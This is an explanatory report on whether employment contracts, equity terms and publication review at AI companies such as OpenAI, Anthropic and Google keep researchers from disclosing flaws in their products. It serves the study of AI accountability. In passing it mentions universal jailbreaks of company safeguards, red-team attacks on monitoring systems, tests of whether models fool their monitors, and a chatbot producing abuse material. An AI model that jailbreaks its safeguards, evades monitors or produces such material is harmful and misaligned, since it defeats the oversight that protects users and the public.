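# Whether corporate employment keeps AI researchers from disclosing weaknesses in their employers' products

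## What counts as a weakness, a disclosure and a constraint

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop much of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence. They employ researchers at every stage, from training and testing large models to adding safeguards and selling access. Some of these researchers look for faults as their main job, and others come across them while building something else. Both groups often learn of a product's faults before customers, academics or regulators do, while under contract to a company that may prefer to keep those faults private. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and asked AI companies to let their staff criticise them publicly over risks.

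Few people are in this position. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing basic facts about several of their largest systems, such as dataset sizes and training time. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and only some of them run its safety tests.

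Outsiders can question a released model as much as their budget allows, but employees may also see models that the company has not released or uses only for its own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts about such models that outsiders lack and companies ought to share. The list covers which tasks the models perform, how long they run without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tried to make the models fool their monitors, and how they score on tests for misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in their October 2026 letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". One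 of them had been working out why the written reasoning of the company's newest models had become harder to monitor, a problem that nobody outside could have started on without the company's help.

### Kinds of weakness

In this report, a weakness is a flaw in an AI product or in the way a company tested or safeguarded it. The plainest kind is a product flaw, where the model gives false answers or behaves harmfully. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described users asking the company's chatbot Grok for child sexual abuse material, which it sometimes produced. The case appears in *Anonymous Sources*, a collection from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns. Another kind is a security hole, which lets someone get past the safeguards or break into the system. Charnock and colleagues recount that British and American government testers found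 several in safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had given them access to, including "universal jailbreaks", which are methods for getting a model to answer many kinds of request it would normally refuse.

A dangerous capability, such as the ability to attack computer networks, is a different kind of weakness because the model may be working exactly as its makers intended. Failures of the testing process also count. According to AIWI's summary, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told journalists in April 2025 that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. This would be a weakness even if a model had no serious flaw, because nobody could know that it had none.

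General opinions about risk fall outside the definition. William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told the US Senate that he resigned because he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own. That is a judgement about an organisation, and a reader could not use it to find or fix anything in a product. Employees also seem to share opinions more freely than facts, and a company can tolerate many such opinions while keeping its test results private. Korbak and colleagues, for example, count 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

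How much the public loses when an insider stays silent depends on the kind of weakness. Any customer may come across a flaw in a released model. Security holes take more skill to find, but outsiders do find them. Outsiders can hardly detect that a company ran a test on the wrong version of a model, so the public depends almost entirely on the company or someone who works there to disclose it.

### Four audiences

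An employee who has found a weakness can tell colleagues, an outside evaluator, a government or the public. Colleagues include managers, internal safety committees and the board. Companies mostly encourage internal reporting, at least in their written policies. OpenAI (2026), for example, has published a Raising Concerns Policy that it describes as protecting employees' rights to raise issues, including those about AI safety. Outside evaluators are organisations, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, that test a company's models or safeguards. They often need confidential information to test well, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, covers only assessments that use non-public information. Evaluators may therefore learn a great deal that they cannot repeat. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks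 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

A researcher can disclose a weakness to a government by filing a confidential report with a regulator or by testifying at an open hearing, where the public hears it too. Some reports to governments are protected disclosures, meaning that the law forbids employers from punishing the people who make them.

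Public disclosure means making a weakness known to anyone who cares to read about it. This report is about that audience, and a company can tell the other three audiences a lot while telling the public very little. But people tend to try the nearer audiences first. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers from 15 industries and found that half made their first report inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last one to somebody outside it. AIWI found the same order in six named cases from AI and technology companies. Anything that delays an internal report can therefore delay public disclosure.

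### Five kinds of constraint

An employer can forbid disclosure by contract. A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from revealing the company's non-public information, and usually still applies for years after the employee leaves. A non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secret. The *Right to Warn* signatories objected to both, and wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone but the companies.

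An employer can also punish, by dismissal, demotion or lawsuit. Retaliation means punishing someone for a disclosure, not for breaking a rule that the company enforces equally on everyone. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed could both be sincere in their accounts. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak and colleagues replied that they had followed the company's norms at the time, while it was still writing the relevant policies.

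Sometimes the constraint is financial. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or options. Employees who leave lose the unvested part, which they have not yet earned, but would normally expect to keep the vested part, which is already theirs. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He was free to refuse, but the threat constrained anyone who could not accept losing their equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

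Filtering is a subtler constraint, because the employee can still speak. Under publication review, a company checks a research paper or post before its authors may release it. The weakness may still be disclosed, but later or in milder words.

Finally, employees can silence themselves without any rule, threat or offer. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought important, and the reason they gave most often was fear of being labelled negatively, as a complainer or troublemaker. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners and found that 25% did not feel empowered to intervene over ethical problems in their employer's software. Neither study looked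 specifically at AI companies, and both concern speaking up within a firm, which is presumably easier than going public.

The chilling effect is a form of self-silencing in which people who weren't punished keep quiet because they saw others punished. Korbak and colleagues believe their dismissal had this effect on the coworkers who remained. They were in a good position to hear about it, but they were also arguing their own case.

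### An invented example

Suppose a company releases a model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and known failures. The card lists a 2% failure rate on a safety test. A researcher at the company reruns the test on the released model and gets 6%.

The researcher should first check whether the difference is real. Six failures against two on 100 test questions could easily be luck, but 600 against 200 on 10,000 questions is almost certainly not. Any careful person would check this before publishing, so the time it takes is not a constraint of employment.

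Weaknesses also differ in kind. The extra failures are a product flaw. If they consist of working instructions for a cyberattack, the researcher may have found a dangerous capability. If they appear only after an odd phrase in the prompt, the researcher may have found a security hole. The wrong figure in the card points to a failure of the testing process; perhaps the company tested an earlier version and never repeated the test. "This company is careless" would be a general opinion, which is much safer for the researcher to state at a conference.

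Telling the head of testing, METR or a regulator might get the model fixed, but none of them has to tell the people who relied on the 2% figure. Those people learn of the error only if the company corrects the card or somebody publishes the new result.

Each constraint could prevent or weaken disclosure here. The confidentiality agreement probably covers unpublished test results, so the company can forbid the researcher to post them and dismiss a researcher who does. It can make a departing researcher's shares depend on a promise not to criticise it. If the researcher writes a paper, the company's reviewers can ask for the comparison with the card to be removed, leaving only the true but uninformative statement that failure rates vary between versions. The researcher may also remember how the last such complaint was received and never mention the result. The company would then have taken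 no action against this researcher, and no document would show that a result had been withheld.

### The argument and its test

The claim that employment keeps researchers from disclosing weaknesses can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Researchers inside AI companies know of weaknesses that the public does not.
2. Their employers can limit what they say, and have reason to.
3. Those limits stop disclosures that the researchers would otherwise make.

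Insiders clearly know more than outsiders, and employers fairly clearly have the power to limit what they say, given their contracts and shares. A company may want to do so because it fears bad publicity, lost sales or the attention of regulators, which Charnock and colleagues note in the case of models that run with little human oversight. It may also have respectable reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not public and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) counts models and the methods for evaluating them as legitimate examples.

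Most of the difficulty is in the third premise. A company may have the power and the motive to silence people who had nothing to publish, or who would have kept quiet anyway. The test is whether someone with the same knowledge but no employer would have disclosed the same thing, as soon and in as much detail. Employment has stopped a disclosure if that person would have spoken and the employee never does. It has delayed the disclosure if the employee speaks a year later, and softened it if the employee leaves out an important figure.

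In the invented example, a university researcher who had the same 10,000 results would very likely publish the 6% failure rate. If the failures included instructions for an attack, the researcher might well withhold the exact prompts to protect the public. So the employer may well be to blame for a missing failure rate, but not for missing prompts.

No such person exists, since the knowledge comes with the job, and the people who come close all differ in ways that spoil the comparison. Academics can test only what the company lets them reach. Outside evaluators often accept confidentiality terms of their own, and former employees may still be bound by theirs. The test also holds knowledge fixed, which is a little unfair to companies, because without the employer's computers and salary there might have been no 6% to report. Some silence also has little to do with jobs. Milliken and colleagues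 cite older psychological research on the "mum effect", a general dislike of delivering bad news. Hierarchy appears to make it worse, so employment is partly to blame, though nobody can say precisely how much.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

When silence succeeds it leaves no record. Other fields have the same trouble, and one of them found a partial way round it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, wanted to know how much fraud nobody detects. They started from an identity in probability:

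Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught, given fraud)

Estimating how common corporate fraud is requires knowing what share of frauds come to light. The collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal made it possible to estimate that share, because about a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen and all of them suddenly came under suspicion. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other firms, and the paper gives evidence that they were not, then dividing the rate of exposed fraud at other firms by the rate at Andersen's former clients gives the chance of detection in normal times, which was about one in three. The true figure may be lower, since some frauds probably escaped even the extra scrutiny.

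Doing the same for AI would require an event that forced some AI companies, but not others, to open their records for reasons unrelated to how they treat their staff. There is no obvious candidate. AI companies are few, and an investigation usually starts because one of them has had an accident.

Comparing known harms with company disclosures also leaves open whether any employee knew of a problem beforehand, or would have published it if free to do so. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator. In half the cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

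Known whistleblowers are a poor guide to employees who stay silent. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers and found that between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. They warn that the lists favour famous cases and leave out everyone who never reported, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of an ordinary employee's risk. It could be too high, since dramatic retaliation helps to make a case famous, or too low, if the people who expected the worst kept quiet.

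Counts of AI cases have similar problems. AIWI lists 16 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. But it chose its 22 published cases from more than 70, and several of the 16 concern matters other than product weaknesses, such as the financing of data centres. Current employees may also be more likely than former ones to stay anonymous. Four of the five *Right to Warn* signatories who still worked at an AI company withheld their names, compared with two of the eight who had left.

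## What employment contracts forbid, and what speaking can cost

When researchers join an AI company, they agree to most of the restrictions on what they can say, before they have learned anything worth disclosing. They may agree to more when they receive shares and when they leave. These restrictions overlap a good deal, so a company can drop one and still keep most of its control over what a researcher says.

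### From the first day of work

The first duty usually comes from a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's recruits signed one that also covered their inventions and continued to bind them after they left. Daniel Kokotajlo signed nothing when he left the company in 2024, but he wrote in a forum thread started by simeon_c that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed when he joined.

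An agreement of this kind covers whatever it defines as confidential information, and the definition can be very wide. In the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff, the definition included trade secrets, computer programs, and "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". Former employees could not disclose any of this without written consent from the chief operating officer. An unpublished safety test result falls well within the definition. The fact that the company cut its testing time apparently does too, since that is an operational procedure.

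Trade secret law applies even to people who have signed nothing. In the United States, a company can ask a court to stop someone from revealing a trade secret, and can claim damages if it has already been revealed. But the law covers less than most contracts do, because it protects only information that is valuable because it is secret. A training method clearly qualifies. The failure rate of a product already on sale is a harder case, because a rival might use it in advertising but could not build much with it. The contract is therefore probably the bigger obstacle to disclosing most weaknesses.

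Employees also owe their employer a duty of loyalty, which broadly means that they must not work against its interests while employed. In 1953 the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. They had revealed no secrets. They were in a contract dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it, and the Court treated the attack as disloyalty. The duty of loyalty mostly ends with the job, but the duty of confidentiality continues.

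Most American employment is "at will", meaning that the employer can end it at any time and for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. A researcher who publishes a weakness found entirely from public information could therefore be fired without having broken any contract. Some laws override contracts and forbid dismissal for certain kinds of report, but when an employer doesn't have to give a reason, it is hard to prove that the report was the reason. British employees have more protection against unfair dismissal, at least after a qualifying period.

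### Criticism that reveals nothing

Many companies also ask departing employees for promises. Usually, the company offers severance pay it does not owe, and the employee gives up any legal claims in return. The company often adds a non-disparagement clause.

Such a clause restricts statements that a confidentiality agreement does not. Suppose the invented company's system card lists a 2% failure rate on a safety test when the true rate is 6%, and the researcher who found the error has since left. The two agreements would apply to the researcher's possible statements roughly as follows.

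| Statement by the former employee | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "We reran the test and got 6%." | Forbids it | Probably forbids it |
| "A university has now published a rate of 6%. The company was careless not to find that first." | Allows it | Forbids it |
| "The company trained the model on this many chips." | Forbids it, if the number is secret | Allows it |

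The second statement is useful to the public because it comes from someone who knows how the company runs its tests. But a non-disparagement agreement protects the company's reputation, which accurate criticism can harm at least as much as false criticism.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

From 2019 until the spring of 2024, OpenAI's exit documents tied a promise of this kind to equity that employees had already earned. The company told people who resigned that they had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units, which are OpenAI's equivalent of shares. The release itself lapsed after seven days. Anyone who signed it agreed:

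- not to make disparaging or derogatory statements, to anybody, that were calculated to harm the company's reputation, with no exception for true statements and no end date;
- to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and to answer for any leak by them;
- to give up legal claims against the company, including claims over retaliation and whistleblowing;
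- to let the company recover the equity, and its legal costs, if it could show a breach.

In return, the employee kept the vested units and got nothing else. The deal was unusual because a company normally has to offer something new in exchange for silence. The release let people give information to government agencies, but they had to waive any money that might result.

The secrecy clause also misled outsiders. They could not account for an agreement they didn't know existed, so a former employee who never criticised OpenAI seemed to have no criticisms. One commenter in the thread about Kokotajlo argued that people who sign secret non-disparagement agreements should not hold roles in which others might take their silence as approval.

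Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to Time, and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He told OpenAI that he could not sign the agreement because he thought the policy unethical. The nearly $2 million at stake was, by his own estimate, about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company but was not yet sure what he would want to say, so he was not refusing in order to disclose a particular flaw.

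Vox broke the story on May 17, 2024. Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted on his blog the reporter's description of a lifelong ban on criticism and a rule that made it a breach even to acknowledge the agreement. Further documents that Vox published the next week showed how the company had used its deadlines. When one departing employee asked for two more weeks to review the papers, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, the company's new documents no longer mentioned cancelling his units, but warned that he would not be able to take part in future sales of them.

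That second threat could do nearly as much damage as the first, because equity that its owner can never sell is not worth much. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from employees. Under its documents, OpenAI had full discretion over who could take part, and it could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero.

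OpenAI backed down within a week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on May 18 that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the provision. His signature was on the 2023 papers that gave the company these powers. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement. What Altman knew would have made little difference to a departing employee, who had only the documents to go on.

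On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released a majority of past employees. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, but kept existing ones where the promise was mutual. Some people were told only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that he could now criticise the company but still could not mention that he had ever promised not to. He asked the human resources department for permission and got it, but others who read the same message may have stayed quiet.

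One or more anonymous whistleblowers then filed a complaint about the agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment markets, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A July 1 letter to the SEC's chair, also reported by ABC News, asked for strict enforcement of the rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. A month later Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to government. The 2024 release expressly allowed reports to agencies, but its waiver of any resulting money, read broadly, might have covered the awards that the SEC pays to informants. The ban on disparagement, which applied to "any third party", might also have deterred a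 frightened reader from reporting.

### Anthropic's agreements

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had former staff who had signed secret non-disparagement agreements. In the summer of 2024, after public criticism, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had begun removing the terms on June 1 because they conflicted with its mission, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

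McCandlish also wrote that people were free to say they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". A former employee replied that the agreement had been perfectly clear and had forbidden any mention of its existence or terms. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements.

One startup founder defended the company by saying that both clauses were standard and had appeared in the severance templates his own investor and law firm supplied. He seems to be right, but a person who refused an ordinary severance deal would lose perhaps a few weeks' or months' pay, whereas Kokotajlo stood to lose most of what his family owned. A standard clause can also do unusual harm in an industry where only insiders can properly examine the products.

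### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff, Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All but two of them came from OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, endorsed it. Neel Nanda, the only current employee to give a name, explained that he had nothing in particular to warn about and had signed because he thought every leading company should accept the principles. There were four:

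1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

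OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. The fourth principle was the radical one because it would have loosened the confidentiality agreement itself, and most product weaknesses are confidential. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily, and should first try an adequate anonymous process once their company had one.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the fourth principle went much too far. He argued that companies had let their safety staff voice worries publicly for years on the understanding that they would not leak. If staff claimed a right to leak on their own judgement, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. This objection is serious, because researchers who are told nothing cannot find many weaknesses. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that, in her experience, colleagues did include her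 in launch discussions, knowing that she might delay the launch. Her reply does not fully answer Achiam, because objecting inside a meeting does not involve leaking. A fair response to him is that the fourth principle was meant as a last resort, which a company could avoid by building a working process for raising concerns.

### What a threat costs if nobody carries it out

OpenAI maintained throughout that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, and it says little about whether the threat worked. Suppose a former researcher has signed the release, holds $2 million in vested equity, and sees a one-in-four chance that the company would take it back in response to public criticism. The expected cost of speaking is the chance of the loss multiplied by its size:

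0.25 × $2,000,000 = $500,000

A researcher who cares only about average outcomes should speak if doing so is personally worth more than $500,000. Few disclosures are worth that much to the person making them, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Even a much smaller chance of enforcement can deter a researcher. Someone willing to pay $50,000 to publish a criticism will keep quiet if the chance is above 2.5%.

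This understates the deterrent for anyone whose wealth is mostly in the equity. If $2 million is 85% of what a family owns, the family has about $2.35 million in total and would have about $350,000 after losing it. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally, whatever the starting point. On that assumption, the one-in-four gamble is as bad as losing a fixed sum for certain:

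$2.35 million × (1 − 0.15^0.25) ≈ $890,000

Here 0.15 is the share of wealth left after the loss, and 0.25 is the chance of that loss. The 0.25 is made up, and nobody knows what odds OpenAI's former staff had in mind. Still, the arithmetic shows why the company's record of not carrying out the threat is weak evidence that the threat did no harm, because the company has no reason to carry it out if it keeps everyone quiet.

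The clause could keep people quiet even if it wasn't legally sound, because most would rather not test it. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now runs METR, signed the release and later got legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. But challenging it would have meant private arbitration in San Francisco, and under the release the loser paid the winner's legal fees.

Barnes is also a counterexample, because money played no part in her decisions. She had sold her equity by 2024 and was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take it back. She had also assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought the clause probably had some effect on her anyway, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. People can be deterred by a threat to their equity only if they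 have noticed it, and some of those who signed evidently had not.

### After the worst clauses went

The problem may have been largely solved in 2024, when the companies quickly withdrew their harshest terms under bad publicity alone. At least one of them, Anthropic, has since put its position in writing. The 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its main public document on managing severe risks, commits the company not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from "publicly raising safety concerns". Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave people free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. This is close to the first principle of the 2024 letter, although Anthropic can amend the policy.

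Outsiders have a harder time checking what employees sign, because companies do not normally publish their contracts. In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, for AI companies to publish at least their internal whistleblowing policies. When AIWI looked at one of Anthropic's policies, it still had to ask how far the policy covered research partners and others who were not regular staff.

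Even if every leading company dropped its non-disparagement terms, the public might learn little more about weaknesses in their products. OpenAI provided a rough test in May 2024, when it lifted the ban on criticism for most of its former staff but left their duty of confidentiality in place. If the ban had been keeping them from disclosing specific flaws, some should have come out soon afterwards. The most prominent statement that followed, the "Right to Warn" letter, described no product flaws and objected mainly to confidentiality. The signatories may have had no flaws to report, but they could not have reported many anyway, because anything they had learned at work was still confidential.

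Barnes reached a similar view from her own experience. She ranked confidentiality agreements and informal pressure among the biggest obstacles to criticism of AI companies. A company might, she said, become less keen to collaborate, or make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. She also pointed out that non-disparagement clauses only affect criticism based on public information. So the non-disparagement clauses that caused the scandal probably suppressed a good deal of opinion but few test results. Removing them helped general debate about the companies more than it helped disclosure of weaknesses.

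Anthropic's commitment likewise restricts non-disparagement terms without releasing anyone from confidentiality. A former employee can say that a model seems unsafe, but may still be barred from disclosing the number that would persuade a sceptic.

Equity also remains a strong source of leverage for employers, mainly through the part that has not yet vested. Startup employees traditionally wait a year for the first 25% of their grant (Walker, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, 2025). OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing it, and xAI made a similar change (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says*, 2025). The stated aim was to encourage new employees to take risks, presumably in their work. Anthropic still had a six-month wait in 2026, and Jacob Coxon resigned two months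 before the end of his (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

A shorter wait helps people who leave early but does not protect the rest of the grant. A researcher with $4 million in equity that vests evenly over four years would still have $3 million unvested after one year. If publishing a weakness carries a one-in-four chance of dismissal, the expected loss is $750,000, which is more than in the example with the OpenAI clause. The company does not need to threaten the researcher or prove any breach, because the unvested equity is lost when the job ends.

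A fair reply is that every job works somewhat like this, and that a researcher in demand can get a new grant from a competitor, so many people would actually lose less. The loss would be largest for someone whom other companies saw as a leaker, which is a real risk for anyone who publishes an employer's test results.

OpenAI has also kept control over share sales since the scandal over its exit agreements. In at least two of its tender offers before June 2024, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity and current employees up to $10 million. After the exit agreements came out, OpenAI said it did not expect to change its practice of letting former staff sell at the same price, but it did not promise to let everybody sell. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left the company in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he could not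 sell until after its stock market listing and a further waiting period. He soon said publicly that leading AI companies were overvalued.

Ho's case suggests that locked-up shares alone do not stop people from speaking, at least when they are offering an opinion about prices. The direct financial interest is weaker than it looks, because a disclosure that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost somebody in his position $7,000. The company's discretion over who may sell is more worrying, because it puts the whole $700,000 at risk and a former employee who is left out cannot easily prove why. Google's staff do not face this problem in the same form, because they can sell their vested shares on the stock market.

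Non-compete terms, which forbid a person to work for a rival for some time after leaving, matter mainly in Britain. California does not enforce them against ordinary employees. OpenAI's 2024 release mentioned "non-competition" obligations, but none of its clauses set any out. English courts enforce non-competes that go no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A researcher bound by one who resigns before speaking may have to wait months before another AI company can employ them, although the non-compete itself does not restrict what they say.

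## How companies review research before it is published

A researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement can still publish findings from work if the company consents. Companies decide this through publication review, in which the author submits a draft and the company approves it, asks for changes, delays it or rejects it. Review therefore largely determines what employees can disclose under their own names without risking their jobs.

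### Who reads a draft, and why

Google's review process is the best documented because its staff have argued about it in public. In 2020 the company reviewed every paper its researchers wanted to submit elsewhere and asked for two weeks to do so, according to an email from Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Reviewers at such a company may look for secrets, legal risks, scientific errors and risks to its reputation.

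Suppose the researcher who found the wrong failure rate in the hypothetical company's system card writes a paper about it. A reviewer looking for secrets might cut a passage on how the company trained the model. A lawyer might object to a sentence saying the company misled its customers, since a customer could quote it in court. A scientist might ask whether both tests used the same questions. The researcher could satisfy all three and still report that the card was wrong. A request to drop the card from the paper would more likely come from public relations.

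Authors usually have to guess why a company wants a change to their paper. A lawyer may soften a word to avoid either a lawsuit or bad press, and a complaint about missing citations can be sincere or a pretext.

Researchers also adapt to review. If they expect trouble, they can leave out the product's name, test a competitor's model or choose another subject. In 2020, Google told researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics. A researcher who drops a project at that point leaves no draft that anyone could leak and has no refusal to complain about.

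### "Sensitive topics" at Google

Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) revealed that Google required additional consultation for research on certain topics, a policy that employees said had begun that June. Eight current and former employees said this review was in addition to the standard one, which already covered trade secrets. The topics included face analysis, sentiment analysis, and any sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Dozens of others were listed, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. The list also included bias in Google's own services, and studying such bias is research into product weaknesses.

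Reuters found that the company had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light in three papers. One was about recommendation systems like the one YouTube uses. A draft raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products. The published version said that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

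Another paper, on understanding foreign languages, originally referred to mistakes by Google Translate. A source said the authors softened the reference after reviewers asked them to. In the final version, they say that they used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations. An attentive reader can still infer that Google Translate made mistakes.

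The third paper showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. Two months later, Dastin and Dave (2021), in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, reported that one author, Nicholas Carlini, had described the edits to hundreds of colleagues. By his account, company lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They also made the authors delete references to Google technology and the finding that models had leaked copyrighted content. Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately and a thorough edit had followed.

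Google's explanation is plausible for a word like "breach", which has a legal meaning, but much less so for "concerns", which a scientist can have without any legal consequence. These cases are also unusually good evidence because Reuters had seen drafts or internal correspondence and did not rely only on what unhappy employees remembered.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The best-known dispute over publication review concerned a paper that revealed no product secrets. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, started the paper in September 2020 with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students joined them.

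In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) surveyed earlier research on large language models, which learn to predict words from huge quantities of text, but ran no experiments. They argued that training these models used a great deal of energy, and that the people harmed by the resulting climate damage were mostly not those who benefited. They also argued that internet text overrepresented privileged groups and bigoted views, that there was too much of it to document, and that models trained on it reproduced its biases. They called a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together without reference to their meaning, and warned that readers trust its output because it is fluent. In one case they cited, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Another risk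 they identified was that users could extract personal information from a model's training data.

Biased output, mistranslation and leaks of personal data are plainly product weaknesses, and Google was already using the language model BERT in its search engine. The claim that language models understand nothing, however, looks much weaker in 2026 than it did then.

Gebru submitted the paper for review on October 7, and Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told her that a group of product leaders and others inside the company had judged it unacceptable. Simonite (2021) recounted in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru had about a week to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several colleagues. Kacholia gave the written objections to Gebru's manager and told him to read them aloud but not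 to send them. By Gebru's account, which her notes from the time support, they included no specific edits. The objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually", was too bleak, and covered problems that Google had engineered its own systems to avoid.

Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. On December 1 she offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for the future. If Google refused, she would leave after preparing her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and telling colleagues that their work on diversity documents made no difference. The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended her employment immediately, saying that parts of her email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of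 a manager.

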